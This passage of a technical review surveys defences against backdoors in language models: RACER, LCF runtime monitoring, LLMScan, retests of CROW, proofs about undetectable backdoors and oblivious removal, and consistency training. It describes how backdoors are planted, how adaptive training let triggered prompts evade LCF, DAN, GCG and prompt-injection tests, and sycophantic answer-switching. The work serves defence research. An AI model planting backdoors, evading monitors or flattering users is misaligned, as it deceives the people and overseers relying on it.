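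Image triggers may need more poisoned examples than text triggers. RACER's six attacks come from *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that mixed poisoned examples with 20,000 clean ones. With 200 poisoned examples (about 1%), text triggers for refusals and added lines worked almost every time, while the two image triggers, the patch and SIG, never worked on LLaVA. With 1,000 (about 5%), both image triggers worked at least 98% of the time.

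The high poisoning rate in the RACER tests ensured that nearly every backdoor worked before repair, but the results may not hold at other rates. A lower rate might produce a weaker backdoor that is easier to remove, or one that disturbs the layers less and gives RACER less to correct.

### Attacks that RACER has not faced

The paper discusses adaptive attacks but does not test any. Wei and colleagues argue that spreading the disturbance over image and text tokens would not evade RACER, because it penalises disturbance in both. They also expect that an attacker who smooths the hidden states during poisoning would find it harder to make the backdoor work. Min and colleagues tried a similar attack on LCF, their layer-based detector, but nobody has reported one against RACER.

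Another gap in RACER's testing is backdoors that need both an image and a text trigger. The combined attack it was tested on usually worked with only one part. In the attacks that added lines, the text trigger "BadMagic" alone succeeded 100% of the time on all three models, and the image patch alone never did. *BackdoorVLM* planted more selective backdoors by also training on examples that paired just one part of the trigger with a normal answer. One of these backdoors made LLaVA refuse 98.8% of the time with both parts, 9.3% with the text alone and never with the image alone.

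An attacker can also activate a text backdoor through a picture. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took models that already had a text backdoor and altered pictures so that the vision encoder's output imitated the embedding of the trigger word. This set off the backdoor even though the question contained no trigger. The attacker needs the model's weights and the original trigger. A complete repair should stop this attack, but a low ASR on the original text trigger would not prove that the repair had stopped it.

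*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* describes another repair method, OrthoPurify, which has passed an adaptive test. OrthoPurify briefly fine-tunes the original pretrained weights on 64 clean examples, compares the resulting weight changes with those in the suspect model, and removes the directions of change that appear only in the suspect. This cut ASR to zero in all 24 main tests, which used only image triggers. In the adaptive test, the researchers penalised such directions while planting a patch backdoor. Once they lowered OrthoPurify's detection threshold, it removed every version that still worked, and stronger penalties kept the backdoor from working at all. Unlike RACER, OrthoPurify needs the original weights.

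## LCF: watching layer changes while a model runs

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), which Min and colleagues published in April 2026, uses layer consistency for runtime detection, whereas CROW and RACER use it to repair a model. LCF checks each prompt as the model processes it and blocks the prompt if the hidden states change unusually between layers. The operator needs access to the hidden states and 200 clean prompts, but does not need a trigger, examples of misbehaviour or a second model.

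### From hidden states to one score

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. LCF takes the hidden state h of the prompt's last token at each layer l and subtracts it from the hidden state at the next layer:

δ_l = h_{l+1} − h_l.

In Llama-3-8B, each of these changes is a list of 4,096 numbers. Some of the numbers vary a lot between ordinary prompts and others hardly vary, so LCF compares each one with its own normal range:

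s_l = ‖(δ_l − μ_l) / σ_l‖,

where μ_l and σ_l contain the mean and standard deviation of each number over the clean prompts. Suppose a change had only two numbers, with means of 1.0 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.01. A prompt that gives 1.2 and 0.25 is 0.4 standard deviations from the mean on one number and 5 on the other, so s is about 5.0. Nearly all of the score comes from the number that moved less, because that number is normally so steady. Min and colleagues report that misbehaviour shows most clearly in these steady numbers.

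Typical values of s differ between layers, so LCF converts each into a z-score: the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that layer's clean average. If clean prompts average 64 at some layer, with a standard deviation of 4, a prompt that scores 72 has a z-score of 2. LCF then combines the z-scores of all the layers:

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)).

Here z is the list of z-scores, z̄ is its average over clean prompts, and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the layers' scores vary together. This measure, called a Mahalanobis distance, accounts for which combinations of scores are normal. If two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8, a prompt with z-scores of 2 and 2 has a D of 2.1, while one with 2 and −2 has a D of 6.3.

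For 32 layers, the covariance matrix has 528 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from 200 prompts. LCF therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix with no correlations.

To set the threshold, LCF leaves out each clean prompt in turn, recalculates the covariance from the other 199, and scores the omitted prompt. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores, which should give a false positive rate of 10%. In the backdoor tests, the average rate was 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a small sample, but 53 of the 56 individual rates were above 10%. The method may also be slightly biased because, as they describe it, each omitted prompt still counts towards μ and σ, so it looks a little more typical than a new prompt would.

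### Backdoors in four models

Min and colleagues planted seven attacks from the BackdoorLLM benchmark in each of four chat models, with either hostile replies or refusals as the target behaviour. They tested each of the 56 combinations on about 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts. They counted a triggered prompt that LCF blocked as a failed attack.

| Model | ASR without LCF | ASR with LCF, all 14 combinations | ASR with LCF, without the failed model | False positive rate |
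|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.9% | 0.7% | – | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 0.9% | – | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.0% | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |

The two models on which LCF failed were versions of Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B, backdoored with the multi-trigger attack, MTBA, to give hostile replies. LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts in both. Min and colleagues leave them out of their headline averages because these models also gave hostile replies to clean prompts, whereas LCF is designed for backdoors that stay hidden until the trigger appears. The 200 calibration prompts presumably produced hostile replies too, so LCF treated that behaviour as normal.

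The exclusion is reasonable for a model that insults people at random, since its owner would soon notice, but less so for subtler backdoors. A model that slanted its answers on both triggered and clean prompts might escape notice, and LCF would probably miss it for the same reason.

LCF reduced ASR to 5% or less in 49 of the 56 combinations. The paper's summary gives 51, but that figure seems to include results of 7.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and 5.5% on Llama-3. The worst result apart from the failed models was 30%, for refusals triggered by the composite attack on Llama-3.

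A simpler version of LCF, which watched only the third-from-last layer, let through just 0.5% of those prompts. That layer therefore contained the signal, and combining it with 31 other layers weakened it. But the simpler version missed 70% of the triggered prompts in one refusal backdoor on Qwen2.5-7B, where the full version missed none. An operator who doesn't know the attack can't tell which layer to watch, so using all of them is safer.

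### What the false alarms cost

Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts contain a trigger. At a false positive rate of 14%, LCF blocks about 1,400 of the 9,990 clean prompts and at most 10 triggered ones, so fewer than 1% of the prompts it blocks contain a trigger. For half of the blocked prompts to contain one, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

Each false alarm replaces an answer with a standard message, so about one legitimate request in seven would go unanswered. Few companies would accept that in a general chatbot. This false alarm rate might be tolerable if flagged prompts went to a slower check instead of being blocked, or if the model handled only a few sensitive tasks.

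The operator could raise the threshold, but this would let more triggered prompts through, and the reported ASRs apply only to the current threshold. A higher threshold would also require more clean prompts, because only two of 200 lie above the 99th percentile and a threshold set there would depend heavily on which prompts the operator chose.

### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

To test LCF on jailbreaks, Min and colleagues calibrated it on clean versions of the same four models. Besides GCG's nonsense strings, they tried DAN prompts, which tell the model to act as an AI without rules, and role-play prompts, which present a harmful request as a creative exercise. As a control, they also used 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak at all. These are the shares that LCF flagged:

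| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request alone | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, LCF flagged 92% of the plainly harmful requests used as a control, so flagging 99% of GCG prompts is weak evidence that it can recognise a jailbreak. On Llama-3, adding the GCG string raised the share flagged from 27% to 65.5%, which is better evidence that LCF responds to the string itself.

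LCF measures how far a prompt is from the calibration examples, so it may flag harmful requests only because they are unlike ordinary instructions. A useful further control would be to test harmless prompts that are just as unusual, such as a request to play a pirate or a question from a crime novelist. If LCF flagged most of those too, it would be detecting unfamiliar prompts in general.

The remaining tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads. The researchers took 100 emails and 100 programming questions from the BIPIA benchmark and made two altered versions of each. One version contained an instruction in ordinary language, such as to answer in a cipher, and the other contained malicious code.

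LCF flagged every ordinary-language injection on all four models, with false positive rates of 13% to 19%. It also caught all the malicious code in emails. In programming questions, where code is expected, it caught 43% on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one case it missed on Llama-3, adding the malicious code lowered the score from 4.24 to 3.65, further below the threshold of 5.57.

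The perfect scores come from an easy test. In the paper's email example, the injected text is labelled "ASSISTANT INSTRUCTION EMBEDDED IN EMAIL", which a real attacker would be unlikely to include. The researchers checked whether LCF was just responding to length, and found that longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones. However, only the injected prompts contained added text. Adding a harmless note with the same kind of label would have shown how much of the signal came from the instruction.

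The same procedure covers backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection, although Min and colleagues write that a single calibrated threshold does. They calibrated separately for emails and for programming questions because ordinary instructions did not work as calibration data for either. A company whose users start making new kinds of requests may therefore have to recalibrate.

### LLMScan: a slower detector that needs examples

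*LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024) also detects misbehaviour from a model's internal activity, but it intervenes in the model instead of only watching it. It replaces each token of the prompt with a dash and measures how the model's attention changes. It also skips each layer in turn and measures the effect on the first word of the answer. A small neural network then learns to separate normal behaviour from misbehaviour, using labelled examples of both.

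LLMScan's AUROC was between 0.93 and 1.00 across five backdoor attacks and four models. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attack, so these results show that LLMScan can detect a known backdoor. LCF is meant to detect backdoors that the defender has never seen, which is harder.

Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan on their jailbreak data, including the harmful requests alone. LLMScan scored at least 0.98 in every test, while LCF ranged from 0.65 to 1.00. The average gap was 0.16 on Llama-3 and 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. LLMScan's near-perfect scores on harmful requests show that the model's internal activity contains more information about them than LCF extracts.

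LLMScan is far slower than LCF. It ran the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, which took 4.7 to 25 seconds depending on the model and hardware. LCF uses the forward pass the model already makes, and slowed it by less than 0.1%.

### CROW, retested by its own authors

Three of CROW's four authors wrote the LCF paper, where they retested CROW on newer models. The table shows average ASRs over the same backdoors, excluding the failed Llama-3 model. The last column is the share of answers to clean prompts that CROW made incoherent.

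| Model | Fine-tuning | CROW | CleanGen | LCF | Incoherent after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 19.3% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 4.2% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 74.3% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 12.3% | 0.7% | 3.4% |

In the original tests, CROW cut average ASR from 67% to 3%. Here it barely beat fine-tuning on Llama-3 while reducing answer quality much more, and it had no effect on Gemma-2. The table does not show LCF's drawback, because LCF blocks some clean prompts rather than making answers worse.

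Any answer shorter than ten characters counted as incoherent, so a correct "Yes" would have qualified. But CleanGen's rate on Llama-3 was only 2.2% under the same rule, so short answers are unlikely to explain CROW's 24.2%.

It is less clear whether the researchers ran the same method. In the LCF paper, Min and colleagues describe CROW's penalty as one on differences between the fine-tuned model's hidden states and the original model's. In the CROW paper, they define it as a penalty on differences between successive layers of one model. The first kind of penalty would hold the model close to its backdoored state, so it would be unlikely to remove the backdoor. The description in the LCF paper may be a slip, and the code may have been correct.

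The retest also trained Llama-3 and Gemma-2 for one pass over the clean data, compared with five in the original. A second pass often made Gemma-2 collapse. The researchers suggest that backdoors planted with LoRA occupy parts of the weights that later training leaves alone. That cannot explain the change by itself, because they had also used LoRA to plant the backdoors in the original CROW tests.

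Zeng and colleagues had found that CROW left an average ASR of only 13.3% for dirty-label attacks on Gemma-2-9B, though mostly on classification tasks. In the retest, the ASR was 99.9% for the same family of attacks, so the set-up must matter a great deal.

### An attacker who knows about LCF

Min and colleagues also trained backdoors to evade LCF by rewarding the model for keeping its LCF score low on triggered prompts. They tried this with three triggers that elicit hostile replies from Llama-3. Under mild pressure, LCF still blocked every triggered prompt. Under the strongest pressure, 76.5% of prompts with the VPI trigger evaded LCF, compared with 16.5% for BadNets and 4% for Sleeper.

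The version that monitored only one layer was much easier to evade, because an attacker can disguise one layer more easily than keep every layer looking normal. At a middle level of pressure, it missed between 35% and 98.5% of triggered prompts, while the full version missed at most 15.5%.

Min and colleagues argue that evasion is limited because too much pressure would stop the backdoor from working. This fits the results for BadNets and Sleeper, which hardly changed between the middle and strongest settings, but not those for VPI, whose success rate jumped from zero to 76.5% over the same range. The researchers did not test jailbreaks or injections designed to evade LCF, which may be the more common threat because anyone who can write a prompt can attempt them.

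### Where in the network the signal appears

If a trigger always disturbed the same layers, a defender could watch or repair only those. The studies disagree about where they are:

| Study and threat | Model | Where the signal was strongest |
|---|---|---|
| CROW, backdoors | Llama-2-7B | Early to middle layers |
| RACER, backdoors | LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Late layers |
| LCF, backdoors | Llama-3-8B | Middle third in 7 of 14 cases, late in 4, early in 3 |
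| LCF, backdoors | Gemma-2-9B and both Qwen2.5 models | Late third in 30 of 42 cases, middle in 12 |
| LCF, DAN and GCG jailbreaks | Clean versions of all four | The first six layers |
| LCF, harmful requests alone | Clean versions of all four | Middle layers |

The results may differ partly because the studies measured different tokens. CROW's penalty averages over every token, including the trigger's own, which can look odd from the first layer. LCF measures only the last token, and the trigger's influence has to reach that token through the network, so LCF's signal may appear later. The early signal from GCG fits this explanation because the GCG string comes near the end of the prompt. The early signal from DAN is harder to explain, since the DAN instructions usually come before the request.

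The studies also define a strong signal differently. CROW and RACER look for the largest extra change in direction, while LCF looks for the layer that best separates triggered from clean prompts. Min and colleagues compared 16 possible signals on Llama-3, including cosine similarity. The scaled changes that LCF uses separated the two kinds of prompt most clearly.

They propose that jailbreaks generally disturb early layers, prompt injections middle layers and backdoors late ones. They call the evidence preliminary, and their results contain many exceptions. For half of Llama-3's backdoors, the signal was strongest in the middle third of the network. For ordinary-language injections, it was strongest in the last third in four of eight tests, including both tests on Qwen2.5-14B.

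Other groups have also found that the signal depends on the layer. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) used hidden states and attention to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts in several other models. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B without its safety training, skipping the layers that reacted most strongly blocked 78% of jailbreaks and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of ordinary prompts. They caution that a layer can be useful for detecting a jailbreak without causing it. LCF's results likewise show where a backdoor is visible, but not where a repair would work best. The best starting layer for the repairs by Wei and colleagues varied between models.

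Some failures leave almost no signal for LCF to detect. When Min and colleagues used it to predict which questions a model would get wrong on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, close to guessing. LCF produces its prediction before the model starts to answer, and a question the model will get wrong need not look unusual.

According to Singapore Management University's August 2026 summary of Min's doctoral dissertation, ULRL and CROW share a design in which they expose a signal and then act on it. The summary extends this design to RAVEN and LCF, where the signal leads to closer investigation or a refusal to answer instead of a repair, "without claiming a universal signal or failure mechanism". That caution fits the evidence, since ULRL measures changes in weights, RAVEN compares finished answers, and the two methods that measure changes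 between layers find their signals at different depths.

The shared design is also so broad that STRIP would fit it equally well. It is useful for organising the methods, but it doesn't predict which signal a new backdoor will produce or whether a given detector will find it.

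## What has been proved about detection and removal

A proof can cover every attack or defence of a given kind, whereas experiments cover only those that researchers have tried. However, a proof depends on assumptions that real models may not meet. Theorists have proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, that a defender who sees the triggered input can detect others, and that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

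### Backdoors that testing cannot reveal

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. The key lets the company get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount.

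A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a security setting such as the length of the key. Against an undetectable backdoor, an efficient test may still beat random guessing, but only by a margin that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n.

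One of their constructions is undetectable to a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The company adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier h. The checker reads each input as a message w, a single bit y and a possible signature σ:

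h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the company sets y to the answer it wants, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into σ. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, so no efficient tester can find one. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one.

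A tester who reads the weights might notice the signature checker, but still could not produce a trigger. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) tested the construction on image classifiers. The attack worked, but checking signatures required a lot of extra computation.

This guarantee holds only if the tester has no triggered input, whereas a runtime detector receives one whenever the attacker uses the backdoor. STRIP would probably still miss the triggered input, because blending in another picture would break the signature and the answers would vary as they do for a clean picture. But another detector could look for inputs where changing one bit changes the answer, since that would switch the backdoor off and ordinary inputs are rarely so sensitive. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that an attacker could use error-correcting codes to make the trigger survive small changes.

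### Backdoors hidden in the weights

Their other main construction is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, which uses "random Fourier features":

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)) ).

Honest training draws each vector g_i at random from a normal distribution and never changes it. Training adjusts only the output weights w_i. The attacker follows the same procedure but draws the g_i from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that g_i · k is always close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −2.5, for a secret vector k. Adding k to any input then flips the sign of every cosine, because

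cos(2π(a + ½)) = −cos(2πa).

The whole sum changes sign, and so does the answer. To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to notice that the g_i line up with an unknown direction in a high-dimensional space. Earlier work had shown that this kind of problem is as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get k.

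*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) presents a working version of this backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also describe a similar backdoor for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. The security of the ReLU backdoor depends on the separate assumption that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

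According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), these proofs work only for a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution. In a deeper network, a change to one layer also affects the layers above it. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extend the approach to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a stronger guarantee, under which even unlimited computing power would not help the tester.

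### Do the assumptions still hold?

The signature backdoor requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof that P equals NP would show that they don't. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether this is true was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long some of these problems take to solve that is stronger than the conjecture that P does not equal NP. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that this does not make P equal to NP.

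The proof for the random-feature backdoor assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that is, in theory, much faster than earlier attacks on some lattices with a special algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, reports no improvement in attacks on unstructured lattices. The backdoor's proof relies on the hardness of problems on arbitrary lattices, without that structure, so its assumption still stands.

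### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study runtime detection, where the defender has both the model and the input that may contain the trigger. They define a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f from a given class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
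3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before learning x*. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on a single input and 0 on the rest. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that answers 1 on x* and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether given f with a random input or f* with x*, the defender would almost always see a function with one random special input and a separate random input on which it answers 0, so no defence could tell the two cases apart.

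With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For rules that answer "yes" above some cut-off, d is 1, because no such rule can answer "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5.

The defender learns a new function from about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labelled by the suspect function. The chance that this sample includes any input on which f and f* differ is at most about one in five, so the labels usually all match f. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

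The proof limits the chance of failure to about 15dε. When d is 10, this limit is 0.015% if the backdoor changes one answer in a million and 15% if it changes one in a thousand. Conversely, if the class can label d inputs in every possible way, an attacker can use just those inputs and change only the answer to x*. The other answers then give no information about what the answer to x* should be.

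This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small circuits. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two programs always give the same answers, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. The attacker changes one answer of a random-looking function, then scrambles the function to hide which answer changed.

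### Detection from inside the computation

For decision trees, defence is faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches any given leaf 20 questions deep. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender only needs to check how deep the suspicious input goes. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs go 20 questions deep, so this check raises few false alarms.

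Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. LCF, which measures changes between layers, is mechanistic in the same sense. But internal activity can also look normal on a triggered input, as an example found by Thomas Read shows. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, the two functions are

f = x₄x₃,

f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

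where ∨ means "or" and writing two terms together means "and". They disagree only on the input 1, 1, 1, 0. Yet on random inputs, every "and" or "or" step in f* receives each possible pair of values at least one time in eight. Longer versions make the trigger as rare as the attacker likes, and the patterns at each step stay just as common. A monitor that checked each step separately would see nothing unusual. LCF combines the scores from all the layers, so the example doesn't show that it would fail.

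The researchers study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the concern behind *Sleeper Agents*. Here f is a fully cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one and x* is an input on which the deceptive model misbehaves. They point out that the analogy is flawed because the trigger in the game is random, while a deceptive model's trigger would depend on the training data and the network's design.

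This flaw makes defences based on learning less reassuring, since a similar learning process might have produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect how a model works out that it is in training. Developers also have the whole training record, which the defender in the game lacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to remove backdoors without needing to detect them, which it compares to washing your hands. The methods use only the model's answers. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a sample, and the correct answers must follow a simple pattern, which the defender usually has to assume.

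The idea comes from research in the 1980s and 1990s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the correct answers follow a linear function f, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 99, and sums wrap around after 99. The model h is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the attacker may have chosen which ones. Instead of using h(x), the defender picks r at random and computes

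h(x + r) − h(r).

Since r is equally likely to be any of the 100 inputs, so is x + r, whatever x is. Each query therefore has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, and the chance that at least one of the two does is at most 2%. If both answers are right, the result, f(x + r) − f(r), equals f(x).

For example, let f(x) = 3x modulo 100, and suppose a backdoored model h matches f except that h(7) is 60 instead of 21. The defender can recover f(7) by choosing r at random from 0 to 99 and computing h(7 + r) − h(r), also modulo 100. If r is 45, this gives h(52) − h(45) = 56 − 35 = 21. The calculation fails only when r is 0 or 7, because only then does the defender query the corrupted input, so the chance of error is 2%. Taking the majority of three independent tries lowers it to about 0.12%, and five tries lower it to about 0.008%.

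STRIP and SCALE-UP also query a model several times, but on altered copies of the suspicious input. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs near that input with little effect on its average accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make the same objection to randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input. In their own method, each query taken alone is a random input from the whole range, so an attacker cannot corrupt many of them without making the model visibly inaccurate.

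The simple shift fails when inputs are measurements within a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 1 and x is 0.9, x + r usually falls outside it. When it falls inside, it lies between 0.9 and 1, where the attacker may have corrupted every answer. In the method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the defender instead picks two random points on a straight line through x, so that each point alone is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. The defender then extrapolates from the answers at those points to the answer at x. If points at distances 2 and 3 from x have answers of 7 and 9, the answer at x should be 3. The defender repeats this and takes the median result.

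Extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor proportional to the number of input dimensions. But the defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. The researchers also extend the method to polynomials, where the errors can grow much faster, and show how to rebuild an entire clean model when the correct answers follow certain simple rules, such as a shallow decision tree.

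### What this means for language models

None of these results proves that layer-consistency methods such as CROW and LCF must work or must fail on real language models. The 2022 proof for backdoors hidden in the weights applies to networks with one hidden layer, which have almost no layers to compare. It also assumes the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, which someone who only poisons the data does not. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in language models, but obfuscation is still impractical.

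CROW tries to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, so an undetectable backdoor would not necessarily survive it. However, the proofs about removal rely on an equation that the correct answers must satisfy, and CROW's penalty on changes between layers has no such link to them. Language tasks also have no obvious equation of this kind. A defender cannot add a random prompt to a question and then subtract the random prompt's answer. The defender could paraphrase the question instead, but if the trigger is a topic, every paraphrase will contain it.

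Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that any network can be converted into one of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent cannot change. The new network has enough redundancy that altering any single weight has no effect on its output, so the gradient is zero. This shows that fine-tuning cannot remove every possible backdoor, though a defender would notice that training was having no effect. The proof doesn't settle whether CROW would fail too, because CROW's penalty depends on hidden states as well as outputs, and LoRA trains new weights.

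LCF fits the game Christiano and colleagues studied more closely, because it has access to both the input and the model's internal activity. A neural network can compute anything a circuit can, so their obfuscation result suggests that no efficient detector can work on every network. A detector could still work on the networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuits, but they also think trained models could be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

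*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes earlier language-model backdoors that build cryptographic functions into a transformer. No efficient search can find the trigger, even with access to the weights, although the weights may reveal that a backdoor exists. LCF doesn't need to search for the trigger, so testing it on such a transformer would show whether the hidden trigger still disturbs the model's layers.

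## Consistency training against sycophancy, jailbreaks and learned triggers

Sycophancy and jailbreaks resemble backdoors in that part of the prompt changes the model's behaviour when it should make no difference. For example, a model that normally answers that 2 + 2 is 4 may answer 5 when the user says they prefer 5, and one that normally refuses to explain how to make a drug may comply when the user tells it to play a boastful genius who never refuses.

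Consistency training pairs a plain prompt with an altered one that adds a cue, such as the user's preference. The model usually handles the plain prompt well, so its behaviour on that prompt can serve as the training target for the altered one, and nobody has to write correct answers. Some versions match the model's answers to the two prompts, and others match its internal activations.

### Matching answers

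Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to ignore answers suggested by the user. Their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), first asks the model a plain question and records its reasoning and answer, y. It then adds a suggestion to the question and trains the model to produce y anyway, minimising

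L_BCT = −Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | x′, y_<t),

where x′ is the altered prompt and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss, and a token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

Chua and colleagues chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes right. If it had always been wrong, the model might have learned to reject suggestions instead of ignoring them. To measure a cue's effect, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong option with and without a cue pointing to it. A model that chose it 33% of the time with the cue and 10% without would score 23 points. Their control was a model trained on its own answers to questions without cues.

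| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square beside a wrong option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options swapped | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average over eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The black square is the cue most like a backdoor trigger. The prompt contained example questions with a square beside each correct option, then a new question with the square beside a wrong option. Training on suggestions more than halved the square's effect, but the control also reduced it by a third.

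BCT did not reduce the effect of the order of the options, perhaps because that cue contains no text for the model to ignore. Chua and colleagues trained on 64 paraphrases of the suggestion, which reduced the average effect of the untrained cues by 37%. Training on only one wording reduced it by 20%.

### Matching internal activity

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first tested whether making hidden states consistent would reduce sycophancy. They gave Google's small Gemma 2 2B model questions with a wrong suggestion and overwrote its hidden states with those from the same questions without the suggestion. The model then resisted 86% of the suggestions, up from 49%. When they overwrote only a single layer, it resisted 65%.

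A deployed model cannot use this trick because it receives only the altered prompt. Activation consistency training (ACT) therefore trains the model to produce the plain prompt's hidden states by itself:

L_ACT = mean over t and l of ‖h_t⁽ˡ⁾(x′; θ) − h_t⁽ˡ⁾(x; θ₀)‖².

Here x is the plain prompt, θ₀ the original weights and θ the weights being trained. If a hidden state had only two numbers, (0.2, 0.5) after the plain prompt and (0.3, 0.3) after the altered one, it would add 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 to the loss. CROW compares neighbouring layers on one prompt, whereas ACT compares the same layer on two prompts.

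ACT can compare only tokens that both prompts contain, so it uses the longest identical stretch at the end of each. If the altered prompt is "A math expert usually answers (B). What is 2 + 2?", the shared stretch is "What is 2 + 2?". When a jailbreak adds text at the end of a request, very little remains to compare.

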